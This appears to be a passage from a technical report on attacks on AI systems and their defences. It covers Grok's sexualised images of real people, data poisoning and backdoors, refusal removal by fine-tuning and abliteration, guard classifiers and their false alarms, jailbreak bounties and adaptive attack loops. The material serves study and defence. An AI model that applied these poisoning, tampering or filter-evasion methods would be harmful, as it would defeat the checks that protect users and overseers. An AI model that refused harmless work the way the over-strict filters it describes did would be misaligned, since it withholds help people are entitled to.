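X restricted Grok's image generation in stages. On 8 January it limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. About a week later, DW reported, X said it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users, and it began restricting some images by location. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. In June,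 IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform.

Regulators reacted quickly but have been slow to decide. The UK regulator Ofcom opened a case against X on 12 January. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* notes a gap in UK law that restricts action against chatbots that are not part of a social network.

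The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January and had not concluded it by early December. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. An EU ban on AI systems that create such images took effect on 2 December. The provisional text, as described in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures, so a general-purpose generator could break the ban too.

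Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies in November. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes Virginia's claim that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". SpaceX's AI subsidiary replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

### Watermarks

A watermark helps people trace a picture to the system that made it. EU law has required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content since August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A developer can put the mark in the file's metadata, which is lost in a screenshot, or hide a pattern in the pixels.

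Suppose a generator hides 48 bits in each picture and a detector reports a match if at least 41 of them are right. In an unmarked picture, each bit is right half the time by chance, so the probability of a false match is

Σ C(48, k) / 2⁴⁸, summed over k from 41 to 48,

or about 3 in 10 million. Among 4.4 million unmarked pictures, the detector would be expected to make one or two mistakes. The threshold also allows for seven wrong bits, so the mark can survive some compression.

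A determined attacker can do more damage to a watermark, for example by adding noise to the picture and cleaning it up with another generator, as Qi and colleagues did with adversarial images. Anyone running an open generator can also leave the watermark out, so a missing watermark is weak evidence of where a picture came from. Detecting a watermark is stronger evidence, although an attacker may be able to copy one onto a genuine photograph.

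Watermarks do not stop a generator from making a forbidden picture. In the Grok affair, the source was obvious because Grok's own account posted the images. Watermarks could still have helped other platforms recognise copies, or helped investigators trace pictures that users had made privately in the app.

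## Poisoned training data and altered weights

Most of the attacks described so far begin after a model is trained. An attacker can also plant examples in the training data, or download a model's weights and change them.

### A backdoor in a classifier

In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to a model's training data or alters those already there. The aim is often to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) built a simple backdoor into a network that reads handwritten digits. They put a small white patch in the corner of 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them all "7", and trained the network on these together with thousands of correctly labelled digits. The network then read nearly every patched digit from 0 to 4 as a 7. It almost never made this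 mistake without the patch, so a test on ordinary digits would not have revealed the backdoor.

One defence looks for outliers within a class. Suppose a training set contains 6,000 genuine sevens and 500 patched digits labelled "7". The defender runs all 6,500 through the trained network and records the vector h that each produces at an inner layer. If μ is the average of these vectors and v is the direction in which they vary most, each picture gets the score

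[v · (h − μ)]².

If the genuine sevens lie at about 0 along v and the patched digits at about 10, the average is 0.77. The genuine sevens then score about 0.6 and the patched digits about 85. The defender deletes the highest-scoring pictures and retrains the network.

Another defence reconstructs the trigger. For each label y, the defender searches for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

E[ L(θ, (1 − m)·x + m·p, y) ] + λ Σ|m|.

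The mask determines which pixels of a clean picture x the pattern overwrites, and the last term keeps the mask small. Making the network classify every digit as a 3 might require overwriting half the picture, but if the network has a backdoor for 7, a small patch is enough to make it classify every digit as a 7. A label with an unusually small mask is therefore suspicious. The defender can paste the reconstructed patch onto clean pictures and train the network on them with their correct labels, so that it learns to ignore the patch.

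Training on web text removes most of what these defences need.

| Step | What it requires | Web-scale training |
|---|---|---|
| Compare examples within a class | A label on each example | The model predicts the next token, so there are no classes |
| Check the outliers | A dataset small enough to inspect | Vast numbers of documents, many of them odd for innocent reasons |
| Reconstruct the trigger | A short list of wrong outputs | The backdoor could produce any text or tool call |
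| Delete the poison and retrain | Affordable training | Training a leading model again costs many millions of dollars |

Fine-tuning datasets are a partial exception, since a company can often inspect a few thousand examples and repeat the training.

### The 250-document study

Training on a huge dataset may not dilute poisoned data enough to stop an attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for a model trained on 260 billion tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For this model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study.

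They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter for each size, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and repeated every combination three times. Each poisoned document consisted of the start of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase, and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

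The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200. A rise of 50 already means noticeably damaged text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned data.

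Souly and colleagues found much the same when they used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer forbidden requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack. In their fitted curves, the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size.

Getting 250 documents onto the web is easy, although developers' filters may discard some of them. It is less clear whether a backdoor survives later training. Souly and colleagues tested this only in a simplified form, with a backdoor that switched models' answers from English to German. Further training on German questions with English answers nearly eliminated the backdoor in one model, and 100 such examples cut its success rate below 30% in another. The defender in this test needed to know which behaviour to train against,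 but not the trigger.

That condition may explain why, in an earlier study, jailbreak backdoors mostly disappeared during later training while gibberish backdoors persisted. Developers already train models to refuse forbidden requests, but they have no particular reason to train against gibberish. Other researchers found that backdoors introduced in fine-tuning persisted more often in larger models. The 250-document result is therefore strong evidence that a few poisoned documents in pre-training data can be enough, but only for a crude effect and in models far smaller than today's leading ones. Nobody has shown that 250 documents could make a finished commercial assistant leak files.

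### False captions

Multimodal models add another target, the link between pictures and words. CLIP's training takes a batch of pictures x and captions t, and for each picture i it minimises

−log [ exp(cos(φ(xᵢ), ψ(tᵢ))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(φ(xᵢ), ψ(tⱼ))/τ) ],

where φ and ψ are the image and text encoders and τ is a constant. The loss falls as a picture's vector moves closer to that of its own caption and further from the others. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the caption is true. If enough photographs of one medicine carry the name of another, the encoder learns the wrong name. If many unrelated pictures share a small sticker and the caption "a speed limit sign", the sticker can become a trigger.

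A person checking the data could spot captions like these. Shadowcast, a 2024 attack that Jain and colleagues describe, is harder to spot because it alters the pictures imperceptibly. A photograph of medicine A keeps its correct caption, but small pixel changes give it a vector close to that of medicine B, so the model learns to connect B's appearance with A's name. A small number of altered pairs was enough, and the attack also worked on models with other designs and after image compression. It could also make a model describe something in a persuasive but misleading way.

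Many products reuse the same few image encoders, so a company can also inherit a backdoor without training on any poisoned data. Jain and colleagues cite an attack that planted a backdoor in a shared encoder and made the models built on it produce false descriptions. In another attack, the trigger was a conversation about a certain object, so there was no strange patch or phrase for a defender to find.

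### Poison that passes inspection

Training data can pass a screen for harmful content and still make a model misbehave, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. Testing a suspicious dataset by training a model on it can also miss poisoned data, because Clarke and colleagues found that some poison has little effect until somebody adds clean data.

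A model can pick up a trait from another copy's output even when the output seems unrelated to the trait. In one experiment, researchers told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 answers that contained only numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on them. This copy never answered ordinary questions in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists to the training data, produced without the German instruction for users with other names or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

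Their explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned data, so training can attribute the German to either. It favours the task, which is the larger feature, and ordinary questions don't involve number lists. The clean lists show that the task doesn't go with German, which leaves the name. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

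1 / [ 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) ],

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q measures how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples and a perfect match, the share is 3% with no clean data, 63% with 5,000 clean examples and 76% with 100,000.

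The effect also occurred in the digit classifier. Clarke and colleagues tested it on patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which were not in the poisoned data. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data increased the share of these that the classifier read as 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%. In another test, a model trained on examples of cheating on tasks gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and 15.7% when the examples were mixed with clean ones, but only under the system prompt that had accompanied the cheating. These experiments used small models and fine-tuning, so they don't show what happens in pre-training. They do suggest that developers should test the whole mixture of data rather than each part separately.

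### When the attacker has the weights

Many developers publish their models' weights, and attackers might steal others. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters and can change the model itself.

An attacker can retrain their own copy of a language model to remove its refusals and get output it would otherwise refuse to produce. The developer can neither see this happen nor withdraw the copy. This threat scarcely existed for classifiers, because someone who retrains their own copy of a road-sign classifier to misread signs affects only their own car.

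The usual method is to fine-tune the model on forbidden requests paired with compliant answers. A few examples can be enough, because the model already has the knowledge and only has to stop refusing. The training also takes little compute with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns a correction UV, the product of two thin matrices, instead of changing a whole weight matrix W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, U has 16 columns and V has 16 rows, the attacker trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by accident.

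Another method, abliteration, requires no training. The attacker runs harmful and harmless requests through the model and subtracts the average inner vector of the harmless ones from that of the harmful ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference r is roughly the direction that leads to a refusal. The attacker then replaces selected matrices with

W′ = W(I − α r rᵀ).

With α = 1, this removes the part of each incoming vector that lies along r. In Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, abliteration raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered from 13% to 85% on one benchmark. A request counted towards the 85% if any of 96 versions of the edit worked, but ten well-chosen versions achieved most of the effect on the protected models tested.

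### Safeguards meant to survive tampering

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) applies the idea of adversarial training to weights. During training, the software simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the original weights θ so that the attacked model still refuses:

min over θ of E[ L(attack(θ)) ] + λ L_retain(θ).

The second term preserves ordinary abilities. SEAM, another safeguard, trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless tasks point in opposite directions. Fine-tuning the model to give harmful answers should then also ruin its general ability.

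SEAM and TAR have both done poorly in later tests. On the benchmark where abliteration raised the ordinary model's rate to 85%, Kuo and colleagues raised the rate from 2% to 73% for the model protected by SEAM and from 5% to 26% for the one protected by TAR. The designers had prepared for attackers who retrain the model, but the knowledge was still in the model and a simpler method could reach it.

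TAR does no better against a thorough fine-tuning attack. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open models, trying up to 40 settings for each. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by at most 10%. Every model reached a harmfulness score of at least 0.74. TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score for Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also cut the untampered model's accuracy on the general test from about 45% to 18%. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training did not prevent tampering either.

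These results differ greatly from what the designers of such safeguards had reported. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of tamper-resistant models often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testing found resistance to several hundred at best. Some of the defences do work against weaker attacks. When the attacker had at most 64 steps and only 2% of the data was harmful, a tuned version of the Booster defence reduced the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help a company that sells fine-tuning as a service and can limit what customers do, but someone who has the weights can train for as long as they like.

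### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Unlearning goes further than teaching refusal by training a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge, for example by making text that expresses it less probable. But unlearning may only suppress the knowledge, as concept removal can in image generators, and further training can bring it back.

A more thorough approach is to filter the knowledge out of the pre-training data. An attacker then has to find the missing material and teach it to the model, rather than just remove a refusal. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out dangerous biology. Models trained on data filtered in several stages usually had more general knowledge than those trained on data filtered in one, but they also scored slightly higher on a test of hazardous biology.

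A filtered model may still be able to use a dangerous document that someone puts in its context. Adding circuit breakers to a strongly filtered model made it more resistant to such attacks, and also adding latent adversarial training gave the best resistance to tampering. Methods that fail on their own may therefore still be useful when the model has less dangerous knowledge to suppress.

Developers have to filter training data before an expensive training run, when they may not know exactly what they will want to remove. They can instead concentrate dangerous knowledge in certain parameters during training, then delete it afterwards. Both approaches suit specialised knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. They would do little about phishing, which relies on persuasive writing and web design that developers want a model to learn.

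## Filters placed around the model

Developers can't remove every dangerous ability from a model, and safety training doesn't reliably stop people from using the ones that remain. Many companies therefore add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it flags as unsafe. Its designers can measure its accuracy on labelled examples, as they could with a road-sign classifier, but attackers can fool both in much the same ways.

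### Where a filter sits

The email assistant could have filters at several points. An input filter checks the user's message before the model processes it. Another filter can scan emails, web pages and tool results as the program fetches them, because a stranger's instruction first appears there. An output filter checks the answer and any tool calls.

Chat services display an answer while the model is still writing it, so an output filter has to judge unfinished text. The filter computes a score after every token or every few tokens. If the score gets too high, the service stops the answer, but it can't take back what the user has already read. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

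### Thresholds and false alarms

Guard models learn from examples labelled harmful or harmless. Many return a score, and the system blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages.

Attacks are rare, which makes false alarms a bigger problem than they first appear. Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages. It catches 95 attacks and flags

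0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000

harmless messages, so fewer than 2% of the flagged messages are attacks. Detecting every attack would add only five to the 95. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

Developers therefore often decide first how many false alarms they can accept. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. Under one limit, the refusal rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

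A false alarm does less harm if the user still gets an answer. When a filter flagged a request to Claude Fable 5, the system passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block some requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. This made the model hard to evaluate. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8.

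Two later changes to the same model's filters had different effects on false alarms. After Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's biology filter at first blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic then rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Better training data can thus reduce false alarms without simply raising the threshold, though Anthropic did not publish detection rates from before and after the change.

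### Small detectors for prompt injection

The filters that need the least computing power are small models that detect only injected instructions. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for example, has versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, small enough for a company to run on every incoming email. Developers train such detectors on known attacks mixed with ordinary text.

A detector that receives only the text of a request can't tell whether it came from a colleague or a stranger. Detectors may also learn the typical vocabulary of attacks. They then flag a newsletter about prompt injection but miss an instruction written in everyday language. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier with such an instruction.

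Detectors that score well on familiar attacks may not do as well on new ones. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites several studies of this problem, including one on how ordinary typos can make a detector fail. Attackers who design their text to evade a particular detector do better still.

### General content classifiers

Llama Guard, a family of guard models from Meta, covers a much wider range of content. It labels a conversation "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories of harm, from violent crime to defamation and elections. Llama Guard 4 is a 12-billion-parameter model that Meta made by cutting down a larger one, Llama 4 Scout. The table gives results from Meta's own tests on model outputs, as listed by NVIDIA.

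| Test set | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% |
| Multilingual text | 43% | 3% |
| Prompts with one image | 41% | 9% |
| Prompts with several images | 61% | 9% |

At a false alarm rate of 11%, the service with a million messages would have 110,000 false alarms. The real number would probably be lower, since test sets tend to contain more borderline cases than ordinary traffic. The filter also missed nearly a third of the harmful English outputs.

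Some categories of harm are much easier to judge than others. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* lists scores for an earlier model using F1, which combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. The model scored 0.995 on indiscriminate weapons and 0.764 on specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice. The lowest score was 0.698, for child exploitation, so a clear definition doesn't by itself make a category easy to judge.

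### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers cover a few severe harms. Originally, they were meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their training starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that describe allowed and forbidden content. The rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for instance, but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals.

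A language model without safety training writes questions about every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreak techniques. A language model also invents further attacks. Harmless questions from contractors help the filter learn what not to block. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate new data.

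The output filter learns to predict, from the first t tokens of an answer, whether the whole answer will be harmful. If p_t is its estimate and y is the label for the whole answer, training minimises

Σₜ BCE(y, p_t) + λ L_text,

where BCE is the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, and the second term keeps the filter good at predicting text. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace p_t with the highest estimate so far, because in use a single high score ends the answer.

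They tested a prototype by offering people rewards of up to $15,000 to break it. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) to make it answer ten forbidden questions. They submitted 113 reports, but none described an attack that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Many of the best attacks exploited the automatic grader, for example by getting very long answers that scored points for incidental detail.

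The prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and added 23.7% to computing costs. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, so they are evidence about a much stricter filter than the one Anthropic could deploy.

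A public demonstration in February 2025 gave a less favourable result. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants passed at least one of eight levels and estimates that they spent 3,700 hours on the task. The filters held for five days, but then four participants passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had help that real attackers would not, because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though it could have updated them in a real service.

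### The 2026 successor

The original system filtered questions and answers separately, and attackers exploited this. They scattered a request through a long, harmless-looking text, or had the model answer in code words that meant nothing without the question. Each part could look harmless alone, as with the photograph of a staff pass. These attacks also made the model less competent. In one test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with another.

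Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. This took 50% more compute, so they added a smaller first stage that screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the main classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything. In the final version, this stage is an activation probe, a very small classifier that uses vectors the protected model has already computed.

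The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts by testers | Serious vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
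| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The cost of filtering has fallen sharply. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The system's probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Out of a million messages, about 55,000 would get a second check and about 500 would be refused.

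The evidence that the final system is more secure is weaker. Testers spent 1,736 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability. At the first system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards between tests.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in that test, but experts working outside the reward programme found some for the version with two classifiers. In February 2026, UK AISI reported an automated method that found universal jailbreaks for both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier protecting GPT-5.

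FAR.AI based its estimates of what it costs to jailbreak leading models on a broader test in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen by an expert. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

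| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

The attacks were fixed in advance, so the zero result doesn't mean that an attacker who learns from each failure would also fail. The test also covered whole products, so it can't separate the effect of filters from that of safety training. Still, Timm and colleagues recommend that developers screen inputs, reasoning and outputs, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

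### When the filter and the model fail together

A second layer helps only if it catches attacks that get past the first. Suppose a set of jailbreaks gets past a model's safety training with probability p = 10% and past its filter with probability q = 5%. The probability that an attack gets past both is

pq + ρ √( p(1 − p) q(1 − q) ),

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. If they are independent, ρ is zero and 0.5% of attacks succeed. If ρ is 0.5, the figure is 3.8%, more than seven times as high.

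A filter and the model it protects are likely to miss some of the same attacks, because companies often build the filter from a similar language model, with similar training data and weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues made their prototype filters from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model the filters were protecting. A filter built from a language model also has to process the attacker's text, so it can be a target of prompt injection. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes injections that completely evaded the company's early classifiers, a problem the company has since fixed.

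A much smaller filter may have different weaknesses, but it may also fail to understand a cipher that the main model can decode. Activation probes are attractive partly because they avoid this problem. If ψₜ contains the main model's inner vectors at token t, the probe computes

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

and treats a high z as a sign of harm. The main model has already done the work of decoding the text, so the probe needs only a weighted sum. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

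Training a probe is complicated because each label covers a whole conversation, and a harmful conversation often starts innocently. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score, z, over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger the filter. They then weight the loss at each position t in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score. A low score on an innocent opening therefore adds little to the loss, but a confident false alarm adds a lot.

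The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they should, though equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and classifier.

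Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about cyber misuse, but found that both probes and language model classifiers still had trouble with inputs unlike their training data. Probes are also tied to one model. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) works only with the model and policy it was trained for. Its training labels came from another language model, so it may have learned that model's mistakes.

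Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. That is plausible for a closed model, because attackers can't see its representations. But an attacker who has the weights could include the probe that reads those representations in the loss function used to optimise the attack, as Carlini and Wagner did in 2017 with detectors of adversarial images.

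### Pictures, sound and video

Many guard models accept only text. In *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard received only the text of each request, even when the request included a picture or video. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard and two others could also accept pictures, but not video. Another guard, SafeWatch, specialises in video.

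Some newer guards accept text, images, video and audio. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes one that takes these in any combination and explains its verdicts. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained another on 181,000 examples across the same four types. They report that it outperforms earlier guards, but they tested it themselves.

The choice of threshold can also inflate a guard's measured performance. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which compares its own guard model with other multimodal and text-only ones, uses a different threshold for each benchmark to convert risk scores into verdicts. A deployed filter normally must use one threshold for all traffic, so it may do worse. The text-only guards in the comparison received only the text, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would handle the full request.

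Questions about pictures are hard to classify, even for a guard model that can process images. Microsoft's page on Llama Guard 3 Vision gives the example "how do I buy this", where "this" could be a bicycle or an illegal weapon depending on the picture. The model did better at classifying answers, which usually make clear what the picture showed.

A company can also install a multimodal guard without using it to check images. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* explains that its guardrail toolkit doesn't support Llama Guard 4, partly because the toolkit's interface accepts only text.

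For speech, the simplest solution is to transcribe the recording and run a text filter on the transcript. The transcript can lose who is speaking as well as their tone. If the user says "Read me my last message" and a nearby loudspeaker adds "and send it to this number", a plain transcript joins the two into one reasonable request. The transcription software may also interpret the recording differently from the main model, especially if an attacker has altered the sound, and then a harmless transcript is no evidence that the model received a harmless command.

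Attackers may want a filter to raise false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studied attacks that make four image guards classify safe inputs as unsafe. An outsider who could do this to pictures in a shared inbox might stop the assistant from working, which is an attack on availability. The company might then raise the threshold to restore service and miss more real attacks.

### Narrow harms and repeated attempts

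Filters work best when developers can say fairly precisely what they want to block. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as developing exploits. It allows much of the lower-risk work of this kind and tries to allow all ordinary defence, such as fixing known flaws. This detailed list still has gaps, because it prohibits phishing that delivers malware but doesn't cover scams with no malware or other cyber element.

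Some legitimate work is identical to an attack, so no filter can distinguish the two by text alone. A penetration tester and a criminal, for example, may need the same exploit. Anthropic deals with this partly by checking who the customer is. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold in two forms. The public form has strong cybersecurity and biology filters, and organisations that need fewer restrictions can apply for the other.

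Filters can also make attacks take longer, even if they don't stop every one. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that UK AISI's experts had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. A less skilled criminal would probably need longer, and every failed attempt could leave a record.

Those records help with the base-rate problem. When 98% of flags are false, one flag is weak evidence of an attack, but several from the same account are much stronger evidence. With a false alarm rate of 0.5% and independent errors, a harmless user who sends 100 messages has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of triggering the filter five times. If the filter catches 95% of attacks, someone who sends 100 of them would trigger it about 95 times. A method such as Best-of-N, which may need thousands of attempts, would be very conspicuous.

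In practice, a filter's errors aren't independent. A virologist doing legitimate work may trigger a biology filter repeatedly, so a person or a better model should review the account before the company closes it. To avoid detection, attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts or practise on a similar model that nobody is monitoring.

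## What happens when attackers adapt to the defence

Attackers who practise against a defence can look for what it misses. Many published tests instead run a fixed list of known attacks against the defended system and report the share that succeed, which usually makes the system look safer than it is.

### What a fixed list measures

Let s(a) be the chance that attack a succeeds against a particular system. A test with a fixed list measures the average of s(a) over that list. An attacker who can keep trying is more interested in

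max s(a), over every attack a that the attacker could make.

The average success rate across a set of attacks can never exceed that of the strongest attack, and may be far below it. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues describe the problem in terms of bounds in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). A successful attack proves that a system is at least that vulnerable, while a certificate, such as one from randomised smoothing, proves that its vulnerability does not exceed some limit. Language models have almost no useful certificates, so test results depend on how hard the testers searched for attacks.

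The list also contains the attacks that defenders know best. These worked on older models, and developers have since trained newer models on them or tuned detectors to catch them. A stranger whose first email to the assistant fails can send another that uses an attack not on the list.

A strong attacker designs the attack around a particular defence and also queries the system repeatedly, revising the attack after each result. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that "adaptive" can describe either practice.

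### Propose, score, select, update

Most adaptive attacks follow the same four-step loop, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The paper, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, later appeared at USENIX Security 2026.

Suppose an attacker wants an email assistant to forward a file, and a detector scans incoming mail. The attacker writes several versions of the email, runs each on the system and scores the result. A version that the detector flags might score 1, one that gets past the detector but has no effect might score 4, and one that makes the assistant search for the file might score 7. The attacker keeps the best versions and uses the results to change how they write the next batch. Without partial scores, all failures would look the same, and this process would be little better than random search.

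Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. One was gradient-based and used GCG, the search method behind many jailbreak suffixes. They used it on only one defence, and they consider gradient methods still unreliable for text.

The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model whose weights change as it learns. In each session it makes five attempts at one goal, receiving the system's output and a score after each. It runs 32 sessions per goal, and the training compares their best scores. A session with score r gets the advantage

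A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the 32 sessions. Training makes the text from sessions with a positive advantage more likely. If four sessions scored 1 and the rest 0, each success would have an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all 32 scored 0, there would be nothing to learn from.

The search attacker uses Gemini 2.5 Pro without changing its weights. The model receives earlier attempts with their scores and writes eight new versions at a time, which a second model rates from 1 to 10. The software sorts candidates into a grid by length and diversity and keeps the best in each cell, so one early success doesn't displace different approaches. The search can make up to 800 queries.

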